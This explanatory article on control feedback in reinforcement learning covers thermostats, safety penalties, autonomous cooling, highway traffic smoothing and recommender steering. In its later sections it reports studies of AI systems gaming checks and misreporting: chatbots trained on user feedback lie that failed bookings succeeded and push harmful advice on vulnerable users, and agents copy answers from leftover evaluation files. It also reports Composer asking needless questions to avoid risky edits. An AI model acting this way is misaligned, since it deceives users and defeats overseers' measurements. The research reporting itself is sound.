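# Control feedback: the risks of reinforcement learning systems that act directly on their environment

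## What control feedback is

Control feedback is the loop in which an automated system observes its environment, acts on it, and then acts again in the conditions its own action produced. A thermostat, the standard example, reads a room's temperature, switches the furnace on or off, and later reads a temperature that depends partly on what it did. Control engineers design such loops for chemical plants, vehicles and heating systems, and usually work out the rule for choosing actions themselves. In reinforcement learning (RL), an algorithm works out the rule by trial and error, training the system to choose the actions that collect the most reward over time.

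In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) described three kinds of feedback in RL that they wanted policymakers to understand, starting with control feedback. They argued that much of the risk in RL enters when a designer specifies what the system can observe, what it can do and what earns it reward. This is earlier than the usual worry about machine learning, which concerns a model's outputs, such as an unfair decision.

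UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the white paper in February 2022. Its four authors were Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a postdoctoral fellow at Cornell Tech with a doctorate in machine ethics; Sarah Dean, a computer scientist at Cornell; Tom Zick of Harvard Law School; and Nathan Lambert, then a doctoral student in engineering at Berkeley. Lambert announced it in a post on the newsletter Interconnects, *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, as a long-term project with the Center and a graduate group called GEESE. A companion research paper, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), soon followed. Aaron Snoswell of Queensland University of Technology, who had commented on the white paper, was its fifth author. The companion paper restated the three kinds of feedback more formally and offered a template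 for documenting deployed systems. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) explained both papers in a longer version of the newsletter post, under the same title.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning system

The *agent* is the part that chooses, and the *environment* is what it acts on. The *state* is the condition of the environment at a given moment, and the *observation* is the part of the state that the agent can measure. For a thermostat, the state might include the heat stored in the walls and the weather outside, while the observation is one reading from one sensor. An *action* is anything the agent can do. For the thermostat, that means turning the furnace on or off. The *reward* is the number that training maximizes. In a thermostat example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the reward is one point for every step at which the room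 is within two degrees of 70°F, and zero otherwise.

The rule that turns what the agent observes into an action is the *policy*. In symbols it is

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

the probability that the agent takes action $a_t$ when the environment is in state $s_t$. An agent that cannot see the whole state uses its observations instead, often a recent stretch of them. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected cumulative reward,

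$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $H$ is the *horizon*, which sets how far ahead the system counts the consequences of an action. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a point of reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a point now; at 0.99 it is worth about 0.90. A designer can therefore make a system short-sighted by lowering $\gamma$ as well as by cutting $H$.

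One more piece completes the loop. The *transition function* $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. RL researchers commonly assume that these two suffice for the prediction, so that the earlier history adds nothing. The probability of a whole run of states and actions is then a product, as Lambert explains. For a run of one step it is

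$$\rho_0(s_0) \times \pi(a_0 \mid s_0) \times p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0),$$

where $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and each further step multiplies in another $\pi$ and another $p$. Those two factors are the two halves of control feedback. The policy turns a state into an action, the transition turns that action into a new state, and the policy has to start again from there. If the designer strikes $a_t$ out of the transition function, the loop falls open: the agent still chooses and still collects reward, but nothing it does affects the state it meets next.

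### One thermostat, three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues class the operation of a thermostat as control feedback, along with cruise control, which uses a speedometer reading to set a car's acceleration, and a dosing schedule that a doctor follows to adjust a patient's medication. None of these examples involves learning. The behavior can look intelligent because the action changes with the observation, but the rule connecting them stays the same. If an engineer sets a thermostat to run the furnace below 20 degrees Celsius, the furnace comes on when a cold snap pushes the reading below 20, and the rule doesn't change.

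Behavioral feedback means updating the policy based on the results of earlier actions. The engineer had to decide at what temperature the furnace should turn on. A learning system has the broader task of finding, by trial and error, the method that keeps the room closest to the target. Lambert and colleagues imagine a smart thermostat that analyzes its past readings and heats more aggressively in winter. They suggest that this trial and error could be the defining feature of RL, distinguishing it from classical control.

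Exogenous feedback is a change that deploying the system causes in the wider world, outside the system's specification. For example, people in a steadily warm house may dress more lightly. Other appliances may draw more power in the heat, and if enough homes install the device, the whole town's electrical load changes. Some of these effects eventually change the sensor's readings, but more slowly than the furnace's heat does.

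The designer decides where control feedback ends and exogenous feedback begins. Suppose the occupants open a window whenever the room passes 22 degrees. If the specification includes the window, the cooling that follows is an ordinary transition, and the agent can plan around it. If it doesn't, the same cooling appears as unexplained drift. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the mathematical version of this point, which is that existing RL frameworks ignore the possibility that a deployed policy changes the reward function, the transition function or both. Control feedback moves the state under a fixed transition function, whereas exogenous feedback can change the function itself. In principle, a designer could widen the specification until it included every such effect. In the Reward Reports paper, Gilbert and colleagues doubt that this is possible in practice, because it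 would need very rich observations and a very long horizon.

### What the loop does with and without learning

An invented room makes the division of labor concrete. In each step its temperature $T$ changes as follows:

$$T_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} 0.9\,T + 3.5 & \text{with the furnace on} \\ 0.9\,T + 0.5 & \text{with the furnace off} \end{cases}$$

The room would cool to 5 degrees with no heating and warm toward 35 with constant heating. The engineer wrote the policy, which turns the furnace on when the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise.

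At exactly 20 the furnace is off, so the room cools to 18.5. The furnace then comes on and the room warms to 20.15, then cools to about 18.6. The low and high temperatures gradually rise after that, toward about 19.2 and 20.8. The temperature cannot leave the range from 18.5 to 21.5, because an unheated step that starts between 20 and 21.5 ends between 18.5 and 19.85, and a heated step that starts between 18.5 and 20 ends between 20.15 and 21.5.

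The loop is useful when something goes wrong. If an open door lets the room drop to 12 degrees, the thermostat heats continuously and brings it back to 19.9 in four steps. A timer that alternates off and on would keep the room in the same range on an ordinary day, but here it warms the room only to 15.0 in that time, because its action does not depend on the temperature.

A learning algorithm trained on the thermostat's ordinary log, without the open door, would see only temperatures between 18.5 and 21.5, so it would have no data on how a room at 10 degrees responds to heat. The furnace was also always on below 20 and always off from 20 upward, so the log has no example of the furnace being off at 19 degrees. A learner programmed to assume that the room follows a straight-line formula could extrapolate, but it could not use the log to check whether the formula holds in the cold. To find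 out by experience, it would have to depart from the thermostat's rule now and then, which RL researchers call exploration. Exploration can leave the occupants cold, since ten steps without heat take this room from 20 degrees to about 10.

A reinforcement learning system's actions shape its later training data because it combines two kinds of feedback, acting on its environment and learning from the results. A thermostat with a fixed rule affects its own later readings but isn't trained on them, while a weather model retrained every night learns from new data but doesn't change the weather. In reinforcement learning, the old policy shapes the experience used to train the new policy, which then shapes the next batch. Lambert and colleagues point out that this entangles the policy's current parameters, the stored data and the environment so much that it is difficult to trace the cause of a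 failure or a success.

### Which learning methods model the loop

Much deployed machine learning isn't called RL. In the white paper's appendix, Gilbert and colleagues formulate several related methods as special cases of RL and ask which kinds of feedback each one accounts for.

| Method | What the system does | Control feedback | Behavioral feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | Predicts each new data point, then sees the right answer | No | Weak and one-way |
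| Active learning | Chooses which data points to ask about | No | Yes |
| Contextual bandits | Picks an action for each context and collects a reward | No | Yes |
| Performative prediction | Deploys a model to which the population reacts | Yes | Yes, through retraining |
| Offline RL | Learns a policy from a fixed batch of past data | Yes | No |
| Online RL | Acts and keeps learning from the results | Yes | Yes |

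Contextual bandits have a policy, actions and rewards, and practitioners often count them as RL, but they lack control feedback. An advertising system, for example, picks an advertisement for each visitor and records whether the visitor clicks. The method treats the arrival of the next visitor as independent of the advertisement it has just shown, so $a_t$ is missing from the transition function. The paper presents this as an advantage, because an algorithm that does not model its effect on people cannot plan to manipulate them over a long horizon. But the advertisements can still affect the audience, and any such effect becomes exogenous feedback that the designers have to watch for by other means.

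Offline RL trains a policy on old data, without fresh trial and error. Gilbert and colleagues expect companies to start there because the risk is lower. Lambert's earlier *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, in Interconnects, proposed limiting some areas of study to offline RL to slow the feedback loop. This slows the learning loop, but an installed furnace policy still switches the furnace at every step, however it was trained. A policy trained on the narrow log above would have no relevant experience on its first 10-degree morning. The white paper acknowledges that a policy that cannot learn online is more exposed to a mismatch between its past data and the current world.

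Performative prediction is harder to classify. The field studies models whose deployment changes the population they predict, as when a navigation app recommends the fastest road and so many drivers take it that it is no longer the fastest. Formally, deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces a new data distribution, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Gilbert and colleagues call this a "very strong form of control feedback", since the full effect of the action arrives in a single step. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives a reason to weaken that claim. In the basic setup, the environment has no memory and reacts to every model as if it were the first one deployed, which makes the problem closer to a bandit problem. The equivalent room would jump straight to a temperature determined by the furnace setting, however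 cold it had been before.

A later variant adds the missing memory by making the next distribution depend on the present one as well as on the model. For example, loan applicants may be able to improve their finances only a little at a time. Kehrenberg and colleagues think this version fits the RL template better. It is also the version that resembles a thermostat.

The line between a fixed rule and a learning one also depends on which rule the analyst is considering. To fit performative prediction into RL terms, the white paper treats each deployed model as an action and the retraining rule as the policy. Retraining is then control feedback if one follows the sequence of deployments, and behavioral feedback if one follows the model's parameters.

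### A mapping or a loop

Gilbert and colleagues define control feedback inconsistently. Their white paper describes a policy that creates a feedback loop with its environment. Their Reward Reports paper says that control feedback "maps observations or states to actions", and that in a chatbot it is "the autoregressive language model itself", meaning the rule by which the model picks the next fragment of text from the text so far. It also calls the 175 billion parameters of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta deployed in August 2022, "a level of control feedback", although a parameter count describes the size of a policy without reference to its environment.

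If the appendix is right, the mapping alone cannot define control feedback. A contextual bandit maps contexts to actions just as a thermostat maps temperatures to furnace settings, but according to the appendix, it does not model control feedback. The only difference is that the thermostat's actions change the environment in ways that affect its later inputs.

Whether training a language model involves control feedback depends on the definition. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Lambert explains it, a prompt comes from a dataset, the model writes a completion, and a second model trained on human preferences scores it. The completion doesn't affect the next prompt, so the horizon is usually a single step. This training involves control feedback throughout if the term means a mapping, but not if it means a loop. The loop begins when the model talks to a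 user whose next message depends on what the model wrote. Lambert adds that developers can also treat several turns of conversation as one longer episode, which brings the loop into training.

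## Unsafe actions in vehicles, buildings and other physical systems

A mistake by an RL policy that sets a car's speed may cause a crash before anyone can review the choice, whereas a thermostat's mistake leaves a room cold. Lambert and colleagues call this problem decision-time safety, meaning whether each action is safe when the system takes it. They tie it to direct action selection, and so to control feedback, because the policy's output is the action.

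### What a penalty has to get right

RL researchers often try to make a system safe by subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever it enters a harmful state or takes a harmful action. Lambert and colleagues mention penalizing a robot for applying a very large torque or for carrying a glass of water over sensitive equipment. The designer has to decide how large the penalty should be, which depends on how likely the harm is.

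Suppose a delivery robot can take a risky route that earns 10 points and has a 1% chance of failure, or a safe route that earns 4. If a failure costs $P$ points, the safe route wins only when

$$10 - 0.01P < 4,$$

so the penalty must exceed 600. If the robot estimates the chance of failure at 0.5%, the threshold doubles to 1,200. A designer who picked 1,000 to leave some margin would get the safe route from a robot with the correct estimate, which values the risky route at 0. A robot with the lower estimate values it at 5 and takes it.

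Such errors are easy to make because rare failures produce little data. A robot that tries the risky route 100 times has about a 37% chance of never failing. An enormous penalty would compensate for the error, but it would also make the robot too cautious. With a penalty of 100,000 points, the robot would avoid the 10-point route even if the chance of failure were one in 10,000.

Timing makes the choice even harder. Lambert and colleagues point out that a designer can't easily anticipate where on a path the crucial action will come, and that the penalty may arrive long after it. If the robot collects its points at once but fails 50 steps later, a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the penalty to about 61% of its original size, and the threshold rises from 600 to about 990. If the failure falls beyond the horizon, no penalty is large enough. Lambert and colleagues think deep learning makes these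 problems worse because numerical guarantees about a neural network are hard to get.

### The stop sign

Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the choice of horizon with an autonomous car learning to avoid obstacles. If the horizon is too short, the car may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign. This wears out the brakes and makes other drivers react defensively, which may leave the road less safe.

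A car traveling at 20 meters per second (about 45 mph) needs 100 meters to stop if it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², so it has to start braking five seconds before it would reach the sign at its current speed. With a horizon of 1.5 seconds, the sign doesn't affect the car's calculation until it is 30 meters away. Stopping in that distance requires braking at about 6.7 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

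If its horizon is too long, the car may learn to drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for congested intersections miles ahead. Gilbert and colleagues expect this to lead to road rage, poor coordination and accidents. They think the right length depends on the task. Lambert and colleagues add that staying in a lane, crossing a contested intersection and routing across a city call for very different behavior, even if the objective is always to minimize travel time.

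### Cooling data centers

Designers have more time to work with when controlling cooling equipment than when controlling a car. In a 2018 blog post, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Chris Gamble and Jim Gao described how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had moved from advising data-center operators to controlling the cooling directly. Under the earlier system, from 2016, operators reviewed the recommendations and carried them out themselves.

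Every five minutes, the new system took a snapshot from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use, and the system chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met a set of safety constraints. Its choice affected the next snapshot, so this is control feedback, although Gamble and Gao did not use the term.

DeepMind described a two-layer check on each instruction from its AI system to a data center. Software in the cloud checked the instruction against constraints the operators had written, and the data center's local control system then checked it against its own. The AI system also discarded actions when confidence in its predictions was low, and operators could switch back to the ordinary rules at any time. Energy savings grew from about 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, as the system gathered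 more data. DeepMind kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability.

The second check protects against faulty instructions from the cloud, including those corrupted by a communication error. It protects less well against hazards that nobody has listed, because both layers depend on limits that people wrote down.

DeepMind and Google later tested RL on commercial cooling with Trane Technologies, a building-equipment company. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues reported the results in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Live experiments at two facilities cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. The researchers named satisfying constraints as one of the main difficulties, along with evaluation and learning from old data.

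### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In dense traffic, small speed changes can grow into stop-and-go waves that travel backward along a highway and waste fuel. In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium of universities and carmakers tried to smooth these waves on Interstate 24 near Nashville, using 100 partly automated cars in the morning rush. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe the RL controller and say that it ran on 100 Nissan Rogues. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, put the number of Rogues at 97, in a fleet of 100 cars that also included Toyotas and Cadillacs.

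None of these papers uses the term control feedback, but each car's speed affected the traffic around it and so its own later measurements.

The policy received the car's speed, its current cruise-control settings, some of its recent motion, and a signal showing whether another vehicle was within about 80 meters ahead. A central server also sent it a target speed, based on reports from the fleet and on commercial traffic data that were about three minutes old. The engineers left out the distance to the vehicle ahead so that the controller would work on more types of car, although the car's own cruise control still used that distance.

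The engineers trained the policy with proximal policy optimization, an RL method that keeps each update to the policy small. They used a one-lane simulator in which a lead vehicle replayed speeds recorded on a real drive on I-24. One automated car and 24 simulated human drivers followed it. The reward fell with hard acceleration, fuel use across this group, departures from the target speed, and gaps that were too small or too large.

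The first version of the reward only penalized fuel use and acceleration, and the simulated cars crashed. Every step of driving lowered the score, so a crash that ended the run could score better than driving on. The second version added a point for every step and a penalty for unsuitable gaps, but penalizing the dangerous behavior wasn't enough by itself to stop the crashes. The crashes stopped in the third version, which counted the fuel use of the vehicles behind, lengthened the horizon and gave the policy the lead vehicle's past speeds. The engineers made these changes together, so the result doesn't show which one prevented the crashes.

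The project also had a problem like that of the crawling car. In simulated free-flowing traffic, one candidate controller raised fuel economy from 36.9 to 49.2 miles per gallon by slowing traffic from about 72 to 52 mph. The engineers kept this controller for speeds below 60 mph and used a different one above that.

The network probably did not keep learning on the road. The engineers exported it to a standard file format after training and ran it on a small computer in each car, and Jang and colleagues describe no further training on the highway. The engineers did repair the surrounding software between days. On Monday, a fault in a trial group of five cars set the cruise control to 59 mph at a full stop. Noise in the GPS signal could also cause the direction detector to register a stationary westbound car as moving east. Neither problem was in the reward, so adding a penalty would not have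 fixed it.

The policy could only request a cruise-control speed and one of three following gaps, of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. It could not operate the accelerator or brake. After drivers commented on the ride, the engineers restricted the requested speed to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average over the previous second. A second limit kept every request between 20 and 73 mph. Each requested speed was a maximum, so the car's own cruise control could still slow down for a vehicle ahead. A trained driver sat in every car.

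### How much of the smoother traffic came from the cars

In a simulation of congested traffic with 4% of vehicles automated, the controller raised fuel economy by 9.1%. An equivalent figure is harder to get from the road test because nobody knows how the same traffic would have behaved without the automated cars. Jang and colleagues judged that traffic varied too much from day to day for a direct comparison. The weather was also bad on Tuesday, when the fleet stayed off the road.

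Jang and colleagues compared vehicles at different distances behind a controlled car, using data from 7 to 9 a.m. on the last three days of the experiment. Close behind the controlled cars, speeds varied less and estimated fuel consumption was lower. On Friday, in the slower traffic, a measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations was 10.23 within 300 meters and 14.40 between 300 and 600 meters, so it was 29% lower in the closer group. They call their findings preliminary.

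The pattern is what one would expect if the cars smoothed the waves, but there are other possible explanations. Drivers kept to assigned lanes, so the vehicles close behind them may have differed from the rest in lane or location. The fuel result is also weaker because the researchers measured fuel burned per second, and average speed was lower near the controlled cars. A slower vehicle can burn less per second without burning less per mile.

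In a later study of the same highway, *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) used nine weeks of morning traffic from 2024 to calculate how much less carbon dioxide cars would have emitted on smoother paths, given perfect hindsight. The average reduction ranged from about 2.5% to 17.5% depending on the day. Passenger cars averaged between 9.8% and 14.1% across lanes.

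Ji and colleagues also list a 12–16% reduction for the RL field test, but Jang and colleagues report no such percentage from the road in their 2024 account. The figure is surprisingly high, because it would mean that about 100 cars achieved roughly the reduction that the hindsight calculation gives when every vehicle follows a smoothed path. The test is reasonable evidence of calmer traffic near the controlled cars, but it doesn't establish the fuel savings across the whole highway.

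### Penalties, limits, filters and override

Both deployments used safeguards in addition to the reward to keep actions safe. The available safeguards offer different guarantees, each of which depends on an assumption about the environment.

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Only that harm lowers the score | For safe choices: correct estimates of risk, and training that finds the best policy |
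| Limit on expected harm | Harm stays below a set average | The training environment matches the real one |
| Fixed range of commands | No command leaves the range | For safety: every command in the range is safe in every state |
| Safety filter | The system stays within a set of safe states | A correct model of the worst that can happen next |
| Human override | A person can take control | The person notices in time and has a safe alternative |

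Designers can limit expected harm instead of choosing a penalty for failure. In constrained RL, they ask for the highest reward among policies whose average harm stays under a set limit. If the delivery robot's limit is a 0.7% chance of failure, it must reject the route with a 1% chance, however many points the route earns. But the robot will still take that route if it wrongly estimates the chance at 0.5%. A limit on average harm also permits individual disasters, as long as they are rare enough.

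A safety filter checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any that are unsafe. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) built a simple filter for an earlier controller, which they tested in simulation. The filter takes over when the time to collision falls to six seconds, and brakes at 3 m/s². To add a safety margin, it calculates this time as if the car were going somewhat faster than it is. The reward also includes a penalty for triggering the filter, to discourage the policy from relying on it.

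The override is absolute, but it can't prevent every collision. When both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, the filter enforces a gap of at least 30 meters. If the leader then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in about 56 meters. At the minimum gap, the car behind has 86 meters in which to stop, but braking at 3 m/s² it needs 150. The gap is sufficient only if the leader brakes no harder than 3.75 m/s². Lichtlé and colleagues note that they add a further safety layer when they put the controller in a real car.

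Lee and colleagues describe a filter that states its assumption openly. It belonged to a separate controller that set acceleration directly, and it calculates a safe speed

$$v_{\text{safe}} = \sqrt{2\,|a_{\min}|\left(h - s_0 + \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2\,|a_{\ell,\min}|}\right)},$$

where $h$ is the gap, $s_0$ is the distance to keep in reserve, $v_{\text{lead}}$ is the leader's speed, and $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\ell,\min}$ are the hardest braking available to the car and its leader. A car at or below this speed can stop without using up the reserve, even if the leader brakes as hard as it can. This holds if the sensors are accurate, the brakes respond at once, and the vehicle ahead remains the same vehicle.

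That last condition often fails on a highway. Suppose both vehicles can brake at 6 m/s² and the reserve is 5 meters. A car traveling at 30 m/s, 80 meters behind a leader at the same speed, is well below its safe speed of 42 m/s. If another vehicle merges 20 meters ahead at 20 m/s, the safe speed immediately drops to 24 m/s, which the car is already exceeding. The filter can still brake, but braking is no longer guaranteed to be enough.

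The controller's behavior makes other drivers more likely to merge in front of the car. To absorb a traffic wave, the car has to open a gap. Ji and colleagues report that in earlier field experiments, other drivers moved into these gaps and impatient drivers tailgated. A model that treats merging as outside interference therefore omits part of the control loop. Lichtlé and colleagues included lane changes in some of their simulations. In the scenario with the most pronounced waves, with 4% of vehicles automated, this reduced the gain in fuel economy from 20% to 15%.

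A hard limit on the gap would reduce the temptation, and it may sacrifice less of the carbon dioxide reduction than one would expect. In the hindsight calculation by Ji and colleagues, an extra gap of at most 32 meters still cuts carbon dioxide by 6–11%, depending on the lane. The calculation always stays within its limits because it has the whole recorded journey in advance. A car on the road would have to plan from a prediction and keep revising it, and Ji and colleagues say that trained drivers would still need to supervise.

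The value of human supervision depends on how quickly a bad action causes harm. A data-center operator may have minutes to notice a bad setting before equipment overheats. At 30 m/s, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 meters before touching the brake.

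## Steering users and acting through software

A recommender system, which chooses what a user sees next, can change the user, just as a car changes the traffic around it. In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues worry that RL would let a platform hold people's attention by "making them into something that can be engaged", instead of predicting what they already like. The user's tastes are then part of the state, and each recommendation is an action that can shift them.

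### Two videos

Suppose an app can show a user one of two videos. Video A suits the user's present tastes and earns 5 minutes of watching now and 5 more on the next visit. Video B earns only 3 minutes now but 10 on the next visit, because it leaves the user wanting more of the same. A system that counts one step picks A, by 5 minutes to 3. A system that counts both steps picks B, by 13 to 10. With a discount factor $\gamma$, B wins when

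$$3 + 10\gamma > 5 + 5\gamma,$$

so any $\gamma$ above 0.4 is enough.

A recommender rewarded for minutes watched doesn't distinguish the first lesson in a chess course from the first in a series of conspiracy videos if both lead to the same viewing time. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a recommender with a long horizon that learns to recognize when a user is about to leave and offers something to keep them there. They think this would make it harder to tell content that people value from content that hooks them on the algorithm.

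A contextual bandit ignores the next visit, so it picks A. The white paper is right that such a method cannot plan to manipulate people, but a system can come to favor B without planning.

### Steering without planning

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Such shifts can be desirable. For example, a good collision alarm makes drivers avoid the crashes it predicts. The paper investigates when a learner that is supposed to ignore the future would exploit these shifts anyway.

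One of their tests is a game that a learner plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. Constant defection earns −0.5 per round and constant cooperation earns 0. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so a learner that maximizes only its immediate reward should defect. Defection is the intended behavior here, because cooperation would mean the learner was giving up immediate reward to influence its future inputs.

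Ordinary learners defected, but this often changed with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate scored well, so the procedure copied them. A company would apply similar selection pressure if it tried several recommenders for a month and kept the one with the most watch time. With the two videos above, it would keep a version that happened to favor B, even if every version looked only one step ahead.

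A simpler learner failed the test without any such selection. It kept a running estimate of the immediate reward from each action, usually took the action with the higher estimate, and acted at random 10% of the time. With a discount factor of zero and nothing to observe, this is effectively a basic bandit method. In three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, because its successive actions were correlated. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it credits its present cooperation with a reward that came from the earlier move.

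Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, showing an article raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Because the researchers built these influences into the simulation, the results show that a training method can amplify them, but not how strongly real readers respond.

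### Simulated users and real ones

Micah Carroll, who had studied how recommenders shift users' preferences, later worked with Marcus Williams and others on chatbots trained to please their users. Their experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, retrained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated ones, and repeated the process with the new version.

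Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. When a booking tool returned an error, it learned to tell users that their booking had gone through. The case closest to control feedback was a set of conversations about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulated user acted on the advice and then rated later replies according to how the experience had felt. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users tried the harmful activity.

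The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users prone to reward harmful replies. The chatbot learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Training favors this because it earns the highest average reward. If a pleased user is worth 1 point and a displeased user is worth −1, good advice for everyone averages 0.96, harmful advice for everyone averages −0.96, and harmful advice for only the 2% averages 1.00. A developer who looked only at average behavior would see very little wrong, and the researchers' standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change.

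Their attempts to fix the problem were disappointing. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking task, the chatbot trained on the filtered data learned to talk users out of making bookings instead of lying about them.

The users were all simulated, and the researchers wrote gullibility into the profiles of the vulnerable ones, though they got similar results without telling the chatbot about it. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can learn through training to identify people who reward harmful replies, but it can't show how many such people there are.

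The effects measured in real users are milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to different versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts, up from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages.

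Some of the gain may have come from the chatbot saying goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said it in every reply. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues say helpfulness was maintained, which is hard to reconcile with the 16% fall they report in this version's helpfulness score. They measured reactions and model behavior, so their test doesn't show whether the chatbot changed users' tastes or habits.

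Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a field experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform. For one week in 2022, the platform ran a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these videos higher for a random tenth of its users, until each user had received one. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

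Luo and colleagues think the recommender had rarely shown some users celebrity videos and so had never learned that they liked them. When those users responded to the reminders, the system began to show them more. On this account, the system discovered an existing taste and did not create one. The random assignment makes it clear that the campaign raised use, but the viewing data could look very similar if users had newly acquired the taste, which is a problem for anyone trying to measure steering.

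### Language models whose weights stay fixed

In the Reward Reports paper, Gilbert and colleagues call the language model itself the control feedback and describe a conversation in RL terms. The text so far is the state, the model's reply is the action, and the user's answer supplies the transition. They treat the context window, the text a model can read at once, as the horizon. This is a little misleading, because a context window limits how far back the model can read, whereas a horizon limits how far ahead the system counts consequences.

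A model can enter a feedback loop just by reading its own earlier outputs. Pan and co-authors studied this in 2024 as *in-context reward hacking*, in which a model with fixed weights uses feedback on those outputs to raise a measured goal at the expense of the intended one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how an agent that writes social media posts and then reads them back with the response they got can become more toxic in order to raise engagement. A loop can also form without an outside audience. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), another survey, explains that a model that grades and rewrites its own drafts may produce text that suits its own grading habits, so the scores rise while the work drifts from its purpose.

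Newer models still do this. *COBALT* (2026) reports experiments in which models revised code using feedback from faulty test cases. The models could change only their own code, not the tests, and even the latest ones often followed the incorrect feedback.

Agents with access to files have more direct options. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early benchmark runs in which agents worked in folders that still held results from previous evaluations. The agents found the files, looked up the expected answer and copied it word for word. The researchers noticed because the agents passed a test case that no agent could pass honestly.

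An agent with internet access could also do damage outside its own folders, for example by submitting faulty code to a software project that other people rely on.

### A coding agent retrained every few hours

When a developer retrains an agent on live use, control feedback and behavioral feedback occur together. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor does this with its coding agent, Composer, though it uses neither term. Composer edits a user's code and then works on the code it has edited, which is control feedback. Cursor also converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights, which is behavioral feedback. It then runs automated tests for regressions and releases the new version to users. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

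In a live comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures.

Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes during training. The first involved tool calls, the commands it issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task. A real attempt scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call carries no penalty because the example is discarded. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

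The other loophole was that Composer lost no points for code it hadn't written, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This was harder to spot because asking such questions is often good. Nothing in the reward discouraged this shift, so the rate of editing would have kept falling. Cursor's staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide, because people trying to get work done will notice it. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Their argument is persuasive for broken edits, but less so for behavior that users don't recognize as a fault, such as talking them out of a booking. Repairing loopholes one at a time may also not be enough. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that the problem comes from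 capable models optimizing imperfect goals rather than from particular training choices.

### Ways to limit the loop

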